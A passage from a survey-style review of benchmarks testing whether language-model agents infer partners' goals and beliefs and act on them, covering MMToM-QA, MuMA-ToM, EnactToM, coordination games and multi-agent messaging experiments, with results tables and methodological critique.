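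*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found similar mistakes in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Three AI agents carried out 35 tasks, such as making two boats. Other models then watched a video of each task and chose the team's final goal from three options. In one video the agents made doors, and a model concluded that they were building a house, although nobody had mentioned one. In another, the agents collected logs and then made a boat from them, but a model chose "collect logs" as the final goal.

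The human participants correctly answered every goal question they saw, while the models averaged 84%. GPT-4o scored 71% when it answered directly and 91% when it reasoned step by step. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL each reached 100% with one of the two prompts. The test has only 35 goal questions. The subtitles also include the agents' conversations and the game's reports on what they made, so a model may be able to read the goal there without inferring much.

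### Losing track of what is already done

Suppose the woman in HandMeThat has just put a document in a box. If the robot hands the same document back to her, it has misjudged how far she has got, though it may have understood that she is boxing documents.

The other part of SoMi-ToM tests this kind of tracking. A model takes the place of one of the three agents partway through a task and has to identify which materials and tools it or a teammate now has. People were right 90% of the time. The best model, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, scored 59.5%, and no model scored above 55.1% on questions about teammates. Guessing would give a score of 33%.

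Many of the errors were simple mistakes in tracking items. An agent made 12 planks and used four of them for a crafting table, but models still counted 12. Models also treated plans as results. Jack set out to collect three logs, and the game output showed that he found only two, but a model counted three. It did so even though the prompt included a warning that starting to collect something doesn't guarantee getting it. An agent that makes this mistake about a partner may wait for materials that don't exist, even if it has correctly identified what the partner is trying to build.

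### Something she saw but didn't take

What a person ignores can also reveal her goal. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for something in an apartment, along with text about the home and the person's actions. It has 600 two-option questions, half about the person's beliefs and half about goals. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass that she can see, so she is probably not looking for one.

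GPT-4V did especially badly on questions where the person opened a container and closed it again. For example, if Mary opens a cabinet that holds a bag of chips and takes nothing, a model asked whether she wants the chips or a condiment bottle should choose the bottle. GPT-4V answered 4% of the 75 questions of this type correctly, compared with 83% for people. Guessing would score 50%, so the model must have been applying a wrong rule quite consistently. Jin and colleagues suspect it assumed that the goal had to be something in the container.

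Newer models do very well on the questions about beliefs but not on those about goals. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4V | 55.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a program that tracks events | 92.7 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 99.7 | 91.3 |

The results for Claude come from *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In their method, a model translates the story into a fixed set of actions, such as opening a container or picking something up. A program runs these actions and records where everything is and what each person has seen, and the model answers from this record. The method also raised GPT-4o's score on goal questions from 43.5% to 85.7%. Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mostly test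 whether a model can parse a story and keep track of events.

Besides keeping track, the record states which objects the person has seen. GPT-4V seems to have missed that clue, so some of the improvement may come from pointing it out. Even a correct record didn't prevent every mistake. In one story, Karen saw chips in the microwave and left them there, and GPT-4o still inferred that she was searching for chips. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining failures, half of them from MMToM-QA. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 of the 40, and in the other 27 the model reasoned badly from a correct record.

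In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and developed PIP-ToM, which keeps a separate record of what each person could have seen, heard or done. PIP-ToM uses the relevant parts of these records to adjust the scores that a Bayesian method gives each answer. Like the program Yi and colleagues used, it improved goal inference far more than belief inference. A current model can evidently use the clues in these stories, but GPT-5.4 didn't do so reliably when Liao and colleagues simply asked it for the answer.

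### Help or hindrance?

When a scene has two people, a model may also have to work out whether one is trying to help the other. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 900 three-option questions about 225 generated household scenes. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may have misled him deliberately, or tried to help but got the location wrong.

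These events alone don't reveal Jessica's goal, so the question also includes the fact that she knows what is in the cabinet. Together, these show that she is hindering Kevin. Shi and colleagues used this approach throughout. Each question asks about one of three things, and the scene or the question provides the other two: a person's belief about the world, her social goal (helping, hindering or acting independently), and her belief about the other person's goal.

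The table shows accuracy in percent. LIMP is a method that Shi and colleagues built on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Model | Belief about the world | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
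| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

The models that Shi and colleagues tested often failed to distinguish deliberate hindering from a failed attempt to help. Most could work out what a person believed when told that she was helping, but they struggled when told that she was hindering. They also misread the videos, especially when an object was small or hidden. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of the actions raised its overall score only from 50.6% to 53.2%, however, so misreading the videos wasn't its main problem.

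LIMP works better because it uses inverse planning, in which GPT-4o estimates how likely the person's actions and words would be under each possible goal. Suppose someone puts a potato in the fridge and tells her housemate it is there. She would be unlikely to say this if she wanted to hinder the housemate. Without inverse planning, LIMP's score fell from 76.6% to 55.3%.

GPT-5.4 has closed most of the gap with people, but the newer scores can't be ranked fairly because Claude's come from Yi and colleagues and GPT-5.4's from Liao and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 41.8% in the first study and 63.6% in the second, so differences in prompts or inputs can matter as much as differences between models.

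In most cooperative tasks that researchers use to test agents, the partner is trying to help, so an agent can safely assume good intentions. Telling an honest mistake from sabotage matters more when a partner gives bad directions. An agent that wrongly suspects sabotage may ignore good advice later, but it will keep following bad advice if it takes sabotage for a mistake.

### Irrelevant objects and small changes

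Wan and colleagues removed irrelevant objects from the HandMeThat homes and found that GPT-4 Turbo did well only after they had removed a very large share of them. They conclude that the model can't pick out the relevant parts of its surroundings.

The test doesn't quite establish that, because the filter used the true goal to decide which objects were irrelevant. When the woman boxing documents asks for "the dusty one", removing dusty hats and trays shortens the description but also eliminates wrong answers. A fairer test would remove only the objects that don't fit her words, in this case those that aren't dusty. If success rose just as much, clutter would be the likely cause.

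In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked language models how a person watching a robot would interpret its behaviour, and tested the effect of adding irrelevant details. The goal in question was therefore the robot's. In one situation, a robot has to carry a block to one of two places. It picks up the block and steps left, towards one of them, and the model is asked whether the observer would know where it is going. The other questions were whether the observer would find the robot's plan reasonable, could predict the rest of it, or would be unable to tell which goal the robot had.

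GPT-4 did much better than chance on the original 20 situations. When Verma and colleagues added a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", its scores dropped on all four types of question. They instead added, in another test, that the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "Can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 right.

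Verma and colleagues conclude that language models don't have theory of mind and only appeared to have it on the original questions. One out of 20 is a terrible score, but the prompt was confusing. They told the model to imagine being the observer and described what the robot did, but also said that the observer couldn't see it. A model could reasonably assume that the observer knew what was in the description.

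A follow-up with video avoided some of this confusion. Verma and colleagues blurred a recording of a real robot, and 75% of 20 participants correctly chose "Can't say". GPT-4V reported that it couldn't see the robot acting, but still got the main question wrong. This is better evidence that the model failed to use a fact it had reported, although it comes from a single scene.

GPT-4 also switched between yes and no when asked the same questions ten times. This is weak evidence of confusion, because the switching was reported at the highest temperature setting, where answers are expected to vary.

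Newer models seem less fragile, at least on simple stories. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the names, colours and objects in a story about someone with a false belief. GPT-5 consistently gave almost 100% probability to the container where the character believed the object was, while GPT-4o gave it between 43% and about 77% across versions. But longer reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that making o3 and o4-mini reason harder lowered their accuracy on complex theory-of-mind tasks.

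### When is a wrong answer a misreading?

Calling an answer a misreading assumes that the evidence supports a better one. The human scores in the study by Verma and colleagues cast doubt on this for some questions. On the five yes-or-no questions about whether an observer would find the robot's plan reasonable, between 30% and 60% of participants gave the official answer, and on three of the five, most disagreed with it. Since the questions were about how a human observer would see the robot, the participants' view was arguably the right answer. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4's responses were closer to the participants' answers than to the official ones.

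HandMeThat has a different problem because it scores answers against what the simulated woman had in mind, even if no one could have worked it out. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with people also requires setting aside its planning mistakes. If those mistakes caused failure in a fifth of episodes at every level, whether or not the model had understood the request, then with the intent prompt and perfect planning it would have succeeded in about 45% of Level 2 episodes and 21% of Level 4 episodes, compared with 80% and 30% for people.

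By this rough estimate, the model was 35 points behind people at Level 2, where it clearly misread many requests that people understood. At Level 4 it was only 9 points behind. If the woman packing a picnic wants an apple and the robot brings a banana, HandMeThat counts this as a failure, even though the robot understood her goal and only guessed wrong about which fruit she wanted.

MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM avoid most of this problem. In MMToM-QA, models only have to choose the more likely of two explanations, and MuMA-ToM states the assumptions needed to settle the answer. People scored 93% or more on both, so when a model answers that Mary wants the chips she left in the cabinet, it is reasonable to conclude that the model has misread her goal.

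Requests that leave the goal open need a different kind of scoring. If four fruits would suit the picnic equally well, a robot that gives each a probability of 25% has understood the woman as well as anyone could, but HandMeThat would still fail it three times out of four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead compared CLIPS's probabilities with people's average judgements, which rewards an assistant for being uncertain when people are.

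## Why do agents with a correct partner model still act wrongly?

Understanding a partner and choosing an action that fits that understanding are separate abilities. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call them literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do or report what they believe, while functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

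### Failing to beat an opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same choice every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by the average regret, which is how much more the best possible player would have earned per round:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^* - r_t)$$

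Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$, $r_t^*$ is the best player's, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Winning every round gives a regret of 0, and playing at random gives about 1.

They also had each model predict the opponent's next move, then calculated the regret of a player who always made the best reply to those predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
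|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but still did about as badly as a random player. The predictions took little skill, because a language model learns to continue text, and after fifty rounds of "rock" the obvious continuation is "rock". When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral what the opponent would play, instead of having it continue the text, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%.

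Mixtral did no better when its prompt included its own prediction, which came from a separate prompt (a regret of 0.64), so not seeing the prediction doesn't explain its bad choices. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 when it was given the opponent's actual next move, and 0.15 when it was also reminded to maximise its reward. Both are worse than the learning program managed without knowing the rules in advance. Llama 3 therefore had the right information about its opponent but failed to work out the reply. Removing the payoff table did little harm, while removing the record of earlier rounds did a lot, which suggests that Llama 3 mostly repeated whatever had worked before.

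The problem also appeared in a cooperative game where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Llama 3's regret was 1.34 with knowledge of its partner's choice and 1.39 without it, compared with 0.21 for the learning program.

All these models are old, and a model trained to reason, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did much better, with a regret of only 0.07 against the repetitive opponent. Yet it predicted just 64% of the opponent's moves, so it would have done far worse by following its own predictions. Its results were mixed when the other player copied its moves. In the cooperative game its regret was 0.05, compared with 0.47 for the learning program, but in rock-paper-scissors it was 0.91. It did worst in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. There it predicted 89% of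 its partner's moves but had a regret of 4.8, compared with 0.2 for the learning program. A player in this game has to consider how its own choice will change the partner's later ones, so predicting the next move isn't enough.

### Using what the partner knows

In these games the partner has no private knowledge. *Beyond Sally-Anne* tests whether models can act on what a partner does and doesn't know. Two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list without communicating. Each has a profession, such as tailor or surgeon, and the list might be "bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches". The right choice is a Schelling point, an answer that stands out to both players, and it depends on who knows what:

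- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", the only word that has nothing to do with either.

The prompt always states who knows what. The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models, using ten pairs of professions and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended word nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, even this model struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most other models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with that prompt and almost always failed without it. Two players choosing at random would both pick the intended word about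 6% of the time.

A model can have all the relevant facts about its partner and not use them until someone tells it to. But many of the failures began earlier, when the model misjudged what its partner knew. The tailor, for instance, would overlook that the surgeon didn't know about the tailoring, and choose "fabric" or "stitches".

The researchers also found many failures in which the reasoning tracked both players' knowledge correctly. They describe this as a weakness in turning inferences into actions, but that may overstate the problem, because a player can reason well, choose "scalpel" and still lose because its partner chose "stitches". Gemini 3.1 Pro also did the labelling, and the researchers haven't yet formally checked its labels against human ones.

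Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, found that small models fail even at simpler signalling. One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to guide another to it by moving, looking, making facial expressions and talking. Most of the 11 vision-language models gave no consistent signals, and partners usually didn't follow the signals they did get. Prompting the guide to consider its partner's beliefs made no reliable difference. None of the vision-language models had more than 15 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the leading ones.

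### EnactToM

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in simulated 3D homes. The benchmark has 300 tasks, mostly for three agents. Each agent has some private information, can send only a few messages and can't enter certain rooms. In one task, the first agent knows which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belongs on but can't enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is but can't enter that room, and the third has no private information about the frame or the cabinet. Each can send one message. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals.

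A language model writes the tasks, so Juneja and colleagues check that each one is solvable. Each task's goal is a formal statement such as "the bowl is on the table, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this". A program rewrites the parts about knowledge as ordinary facts that a standard planner can handle. The planner may mark an agent as knowing something if the agent is in a position to see it or if a teammate tells the agent in a message. If the planner can reach the goal within the message limits, the task is solvable.

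The planner has access to everyone's private information, so its solution doesn't show that the agents could find one themselves. It can also miss physical obstacles. Juneja and colleagues therefore give agents all the private information, have them try each task, and discard the tasks they fail. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even for agents with all the information.

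Each task produces two scores. Task success depends only on the physical goals, such as the bowl being on the table. The parts about knowledge become questions that the agents answer afterwards, such as whether agent 2 would report that a certain cabinet is open. Every model attempts each task three times, and the table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage with correct belief answers.

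| Model | Standard: task | Standard: beliefs | Hard: task | Hard: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

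Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard tasks no model succeeded at the same task three times out of three (0.0%), while the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. However, the 45.0% is for single attempts, and the matching task success rate is 5.2%. Requiring three correct attempts out of three lowers the belief score to 16.4%. The gap is large by either standard, but the 0.0% adds little to the 5.2%, because a model that succeeds about one time in twenty will hardly ever succeed three times running.

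### Is the gap real?

On the standard tasks, there is no gap on average between belief scores and task performance. Four of the seven models, including Gemini-Pro, did better at the tasks than at the belief questions. The gap appears only on the hard tasks, partly because belief scores more than doubled there, so the belief questions seem to have been easier on those tasks.

The way the hard tasks were created would also favour a gap between task and belief scores. The model that wrote them worked from example tasks, 90% of which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. According to an appendix, a new task normally entered the benchmark only if the screening model failed it with private information and succeeded without it. This procedure selects for tasks that models fail but not for belief questions they get wrong, so it would lower task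 scores relative to belief scores even if models were equally good at both.

Selection doesn't fully explain the drop, because Gemini-Pro supplied none of the example failures and still fell from 39.2% to 6.7%. The hard tasks are evidently harder for models in general. How much harder is uncertain, because the percentages and standard errors fit 40 tasks per set, not the 150 that Juneja and colleagues describe. Three of the models also had missing attempts, which counted as failures.

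Juneja and colleagues report only separate totals for the belief questions and the tasks, which don't show how often an agent answered the questions correctly but failed the same task. They had the data for this comparison. The questions may also concern a different fact from the one that decided the task. For example, an agent could know that its teammate saw an open cabinet but not know where the picture frame should go.

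Their reading of individual failures is more informative. They examined 40 and attributed 37 of them (93%) to five kinds of mistake about what teammates knew, could do or would do:

- Withholding information (7 cases). In the picture-frame task, the agent that knew the right cabinet spent 15 turns on other jobs before mentioning it. By then its teammates had guessed and used the wrong one.
- Breaking a chain of knowledge (8 cases). An agent opened a fridge and never told the teammates who were supposed to know.
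- Wasting scarce messages (4 cases). An agent that knew the right table tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach, then told the one it could reach something less important.
- Ignoring a teammate's limits. An agent twice asked a teammate to put a bowl down in a kitchen that the teammate couldn't enter.
- Mishandling private goals. One agent closed a fridge that the team needed open, because its private goal required it closed. Others announced their private goals immediately, which made them easy to block.

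Juneja and colleagues give no counts for the last two.

Few of these examples clearly show an agent with a correct partner model acting against it. The agent that kept quiet about the cabinet probably never considered that its teammates would guess. It might have answered correctly if asked what its teammates knew, but nobody asked until the task was over. The agent that closed the fridge may have understood its teammates but preferred its own goal. Leaving teammates uninformed about an open fridge can't by itself cause a failure, because only the physical goals count. Two turns before that team stopped, one agent reported that it still had to find a bottle, which may be why the task failed.

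Another result supports Juneja and colleagues' view that the hard part is deciding whom to tell and when. When they allowed private instructions that spelled this out, such as "ask agent 1 to open the fridge and relay the result to agent 2", the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents could carry out such plans but often didn't come up with them.

None of the seven models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with the word lists suggest that a capable model can close much of the gap when the task is short and the prompt states who knows what. In a household task, the agent has to keep track of who knows what on its own while doing other work.

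### Interrupting an outdated plan

An agent can also choose a good action but continue it after its partner changes plans. Suppose the agent sets off to wash plates because its partner is cooking rice. When the agent is halfway to the sink, the partner heads there too. If the agent reconsiders only when its current skill ends, both will wash plates, even though the agent has correctly noticed what its partner is doing.

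Goel and colleagues designed BayesBeliefAgent to deal with this. It keeps a probability for each skill the partner might be carrying out and updates it by inverse planning:

$$b_t(k) \propto b_0(k)\prod_{l}\pi(a_l \mid k)$$

The starting probability $b_0(k)$ is proportional to one plus the number of times the partner seems to have completed skill $k$ so far. The factor $\pi(a_l \mid k)$ is the probability of the partner's move $a_l$ if the partner is carrying out skill $k$. The agent doesn't know how its partner chooses moves, so it uses its own controller to estimate this probability. The product covers up to ten moves since the partner last finished a skill.

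Suppose there are six possible skills, and the partner has washed plates three times and prepared rice once. The starting probabilities are 4/10 for plates, 2/10 for rice and 1/10 for each of the others. Suppose the partner's latest moves have a probability of 0.02 if the partner is washing plates, 0.10 if they are preparing rice and almost zero for any other skill. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.008 for plates and 0.020 for rice, so the probability of rice rises to 71%.

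The agent interrupts its own skill and has the language model plan again when all of these conditions hold:

- The partner's recent moves have a combined probability below 0.04 under the skill the agent had thought most likely.
- The agent was at least 65% confident in that skill, and its best guess had stayed the same for three updates.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill and hasn't interrupted itself in the last six steps.

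It checks the moves before updating its probabilities, because the updated estimate would already have adjusted to a surprising move, leaving no contradiction to detect.

### How often a correct estimate led to the wrong skill

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in burrito-making kitchens with 12 trained partners, each with its own preferences. Their main measure, the belief-action gap, considers only decision points at which the agent correctly estimated its partner's skill. It is the share of those points at which the agent chose or continued a skill that didn't complement the partner's. EnactToM doesn't isolate these cases.

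| Kitchen | Estimate correct | Gap without interruptions | Gap with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 78–79% | 41% | 20% |
| Ring | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Forced Coordination | 60–61% | 47% | 42% |

The main text identifies the agent without interruptions as ProAgent, but an appendix caption identifies it as BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions turned off, and the differences exactly match those reported for that version. If the caption is right, the two agents differ only in whether they can use interruptions. Both agents estimated the partner's skill equally well, so the smaller gap came from how the agent used the estimate.

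The size of the gap depends on a fixed table of which skills complement which. If the partner is preparing meat, for example, the agent may prepare rice, deal with plates or assemble a burrito. Serving isn't on that list, so an agent that delivers a finished burrito while its partner chops meat counts as acting wrongly. Some of the remaining 20% may therefore be sensible behaviour.

Goel and colleagues also varied whether the agent included its estimate in the language model's prompt, used it to trigger interruptions, did both, or did neither. The table shows average rewards with GPT-4o. Each group of partners had a preference about the jobs listed.

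| Kitchen and partners | Neither | Prompt only | Interruptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,405 | 1,533 |
| Open, chopping and boiling rice | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,015 | 1,110 | 1,325 | 1,420 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, chopping and boiling rice | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

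In two of the open-kitchen settings, telling the language model what its partner was doing added about 100 points, while using the same information to interrupt the model added more than 300. These were the only settings where adding interruptions to the prompt raised the reward by more than chance could easily explain. The gap between the model's estimate and its actions narrowed reliably in five of seven settings, so acting on the estimate more consistently didn't always earn more.

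With the plating and washing partners in the open kitchen, the agent interrupted itself only twice per game on average, yet this raised the reward by 29% and cut the gap from 43% to 17%. The time saved directly seems too small to explain this effect. A skill normally times out after 30 steps, so two interruptions can directly save about 60 of the game's 2,400 steps, or 2.5%. Perhaps a single interruption sometimes ends a pattern in the pair's behavior that would otherwise have lasted for hundreds of steps, but Goel and colleagues don't show that this happened.

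### Could the agent just replan more often?

Goel and colleagues compared their replanning trigger with three simpler ones: replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finishes a skill or is holding something relevant, and asking another language model whether to replan. Their results contradict their claim that simple triggers can match the reward of their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, only by replanning more than 100 times per game. With the plating and washing partners in the open kitchen, the ten-step rule earned 1,490 points with 43 replans, while BayesBeliefAgent earned 1,533 with 2. With the partners who fetched ingredients, the rule earned 1,395 with 51 replans, while BayesBeliefAgent earned 1,420 with 3. With the third group of partners, the rule earned 515 with 15 replans, well above BayesBeliefAgent's 337.

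The main benefit of the Bayesian trigger is therefore that it needs far fewer language-model calls, which matters if each call is slow or expensive. Where calls are fast and cheap, reconsidering every few steps seems to work about as well and doesn't require a list of the partner's possible skills.

Neither approach helps if the language model chooses badly when it reconsiders. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 changed the gap by at most three percentage points in the open and ring kitchens. BayesBeliefAgent beat ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds in most settings, but the best trained agent outscored it in every ring and Forced Coordination setting. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone, BayesBeliefAgent averaged at most 18 points with GPT-4o, and changing the trigger made almost no difference. Goel and colleagues conclude that the language model's planning is still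 a major bottleneck.

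## When do agents send too many messages, or the wrong ones?

An agent can choose its messages badly, just as it can choose other actions badly. It can tell its partner something the partner already knows, pass on a mistake, or fail to mention a fact the partner needs.

### What a message costs

Suppose Alice and Bob are looking for a phone in a home with a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom. Searching a room takes 10 steps, and sending a message takes one. Alice has just searched the kitchen and found nothing. Bob is finishing the bedroom and will pick one of the other three rooms at random. He has a one-in-three chance of repeating Alice's search of the kitchen, so telling him the phone isn't there saves him about 3.3 steps on average and takes Alice one.

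More generally, a message is worth sending if

$$p\,S > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that it changes what the partner does, $S$ is the number of steps the change saves, and $c$ is the cost of sending it. In this example, $p$ has to be above 1/10. If Bob watched Alice search the kitchen, $p$ is close to zero and the message wastes a step. If it reaches him when he is already six steps into the kitchen, it can save only four. Watching is usually enough when the partners share a room. Messages are worth more when the partners are apart, or when the useful fact is invisible, such as where one of them plans to go next.

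Even when a message doesn't use up a step, language models take time to write and read it, and it makes the partner's prompt longer. *Communication to Completion* (2025) reports that, in a simulated workplace, agents free to message each other at any time used 14.55 hours on complex tasks, compared with 7.02 hours for agents that weighed whether a message was worth sending. In some experiments, agents don't have to make that decision. When Szlatincsán and colleagues shared object knowledge between agents in PARTNR, the simulator did it automatically.

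### Draft the message, then decide

Zhang, Du and colleagues (*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, 2023) built CoELA, an agent that compares each message with the other actions it could take. At each decision, GPT-4 drafts a message using the agent's memory of the home, the task, its partner and their recent conversation. The draft joins a list of possible actions, such as exploring the room or picking up an object, and a second call to GPT-4 chooses one. A message can have at most 500 characters, and in the household test, sending one takes a time step.

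In the C-WAH test, two agents do chores such as setting a dinner table. In TDW-MAT, they have a limited time to carry ten objects to a bed. Zhang, Du and colleagues compared CoELA with planning programs that don't use a language model. The C-WAH planner infers its partner's intentions from the actions it observes.

| Team | C-WAH, exact descriptions (steps) | C-WAH, camera images (steps) | TDW-MAT (objects moved) |
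|---|---|---|---|
| One planner alone | 111 | 141 | 43% |
| Two planners | 75 | 103 | 61% |
| Planner and CoELA | 59 | 94 | 69% |
| Two CoELA agents | 57 | 92 | 71% |

Zhang, Du and colleagues emphasise an improvement of more than 40%, but this is relative to one planner working alone, so it includes the benefit of adding a second agent. Two CoELA agents needed 24% fewer steps than two planners with exact descriptions and 11% fewer with camera images. Each CoELA result comes from a single run, and C-WAH has only ten episodes, so the small gaps between the last two rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

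Communication doesn't seem to explain CoELA's lead. When the researchers turned off messages between two CoELA agents, performance didn't drop significantly, apparently because sending messages used about as many turns as it saved. Removing the memory nearly doubled the number of steps. Messages mattered more when the partner was a person.

Agents can send unnecessary messages when they have a poor model of their partner. In one case, Alice saw Bob holding a container in one hand and an object in the other, concluded that he might not know how containers work, and sent him instructions. Bob was already putting the object in the container, as Alice would have seen if she had watched him a moment longer.

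Later experiments on TDW-MAT also suggest that more communication is not better. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* compares CoELA with CaPo, whose agents hold multi-round discussions when certain events occur, and with CoBel-World, whose agents speak only when they expect a problem. Before sending a message, a CoBel-World agent checks whether one partner knows something the other doesn't and whether their plans clash, for instance if both are about to explore the same room. The table gives the amount of communication relative to CoELA with the same model.

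| Model | Objects moved: CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World | Communication: CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 65% | 85% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 57% | 80% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 85% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

CaPo communicated the most and moved the fewest objects with every model. Two planners that didn't communicate moved 76% of the objects, more than either talkative method did with DeepSeek. But the three methods also plan differently, so the table doesn't show that CoBel-World did better because it communicated less.

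### Three agents with nobody in charge

With three or more agents, messages can also contradict each other. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended CoELA's design to larger teams doing chores in VirtualHome. Each time step begins with a round of communication, in which an agent can message everyone, message particular teammates or stay silent. Messages therefore use up no time steps, so if they slow the team down, it must be by distracting or confusing the agents.

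Guo and colleagues found six kinds of ineffective communication in the logs:

- Duplicated message: Agent 1 tells Agent 3 that it will check the stove for wine, and Agent 2 then tells Agent 3 the same thing.
- Repeated command: two agents each send a third to look for wine in the bathroom.
- Conflicting command: one agent sends Agent 3 to find juice and check the bathroom cabinet, while another sends it to the kitchen containers.
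- Conflicting plans: Agent 3 promises one teammate that it will check the kitchen appliances, and another that it will search the bedroom and bathroom.
- Improper delegation: Agent 1 asks Agent 2 to continue checking the kitchen cabinets, and Agent 2 passes the job to Agent 3.
- Ignored request: Agent 2 asks whether Agent 3 has found anything in the living room, and Agent 3 replies that it hasn't explored the bathroom yet.

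Only the first two involve saying too much. A limit on message length wouldn't prevent the conflicting orders, and it could make ignored requests more common. Guo and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurred, but they did have GPT-4 classify the messages. In teams without a leader, agents told others what to do in about half of their messages and asked for guidance in fewer than a tenth.

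The attempted remedy was a line in the prompt naming one agent as leader. Some teams were also allowed to correct the leader, or held an election about every ten steps. The table shows average steps to finish and communication tokens per step.

| Team | Organisation | Steps | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 agents | No leader | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| | Leader | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| | Leader whom others may correct | 50.7 | 63.5 |
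| | Elections | 49.2 | 135.0 |
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | No leader | 103.0 | 53.7 |
| | Leader | 92.9 | 59.9 |
| | Leader whom others may correct | 94.2 | 60.5 |
| One GPT-4, two GPT-3.5 | No leader | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| | GPT-4 leads | 73.3 | 55.8 |
| | GPT-3.5 leads | 75.7 | 58.4 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough token total for each job. Among the GPT-4 agents, naming a leader cut the total from about 3,900 tokens to 3,000. Teams that held elections used about 6,600 tokens but finished soonest. With a leader, the GPT-3.5 agents finished sooner but talked more at each step, so their total barely changed.

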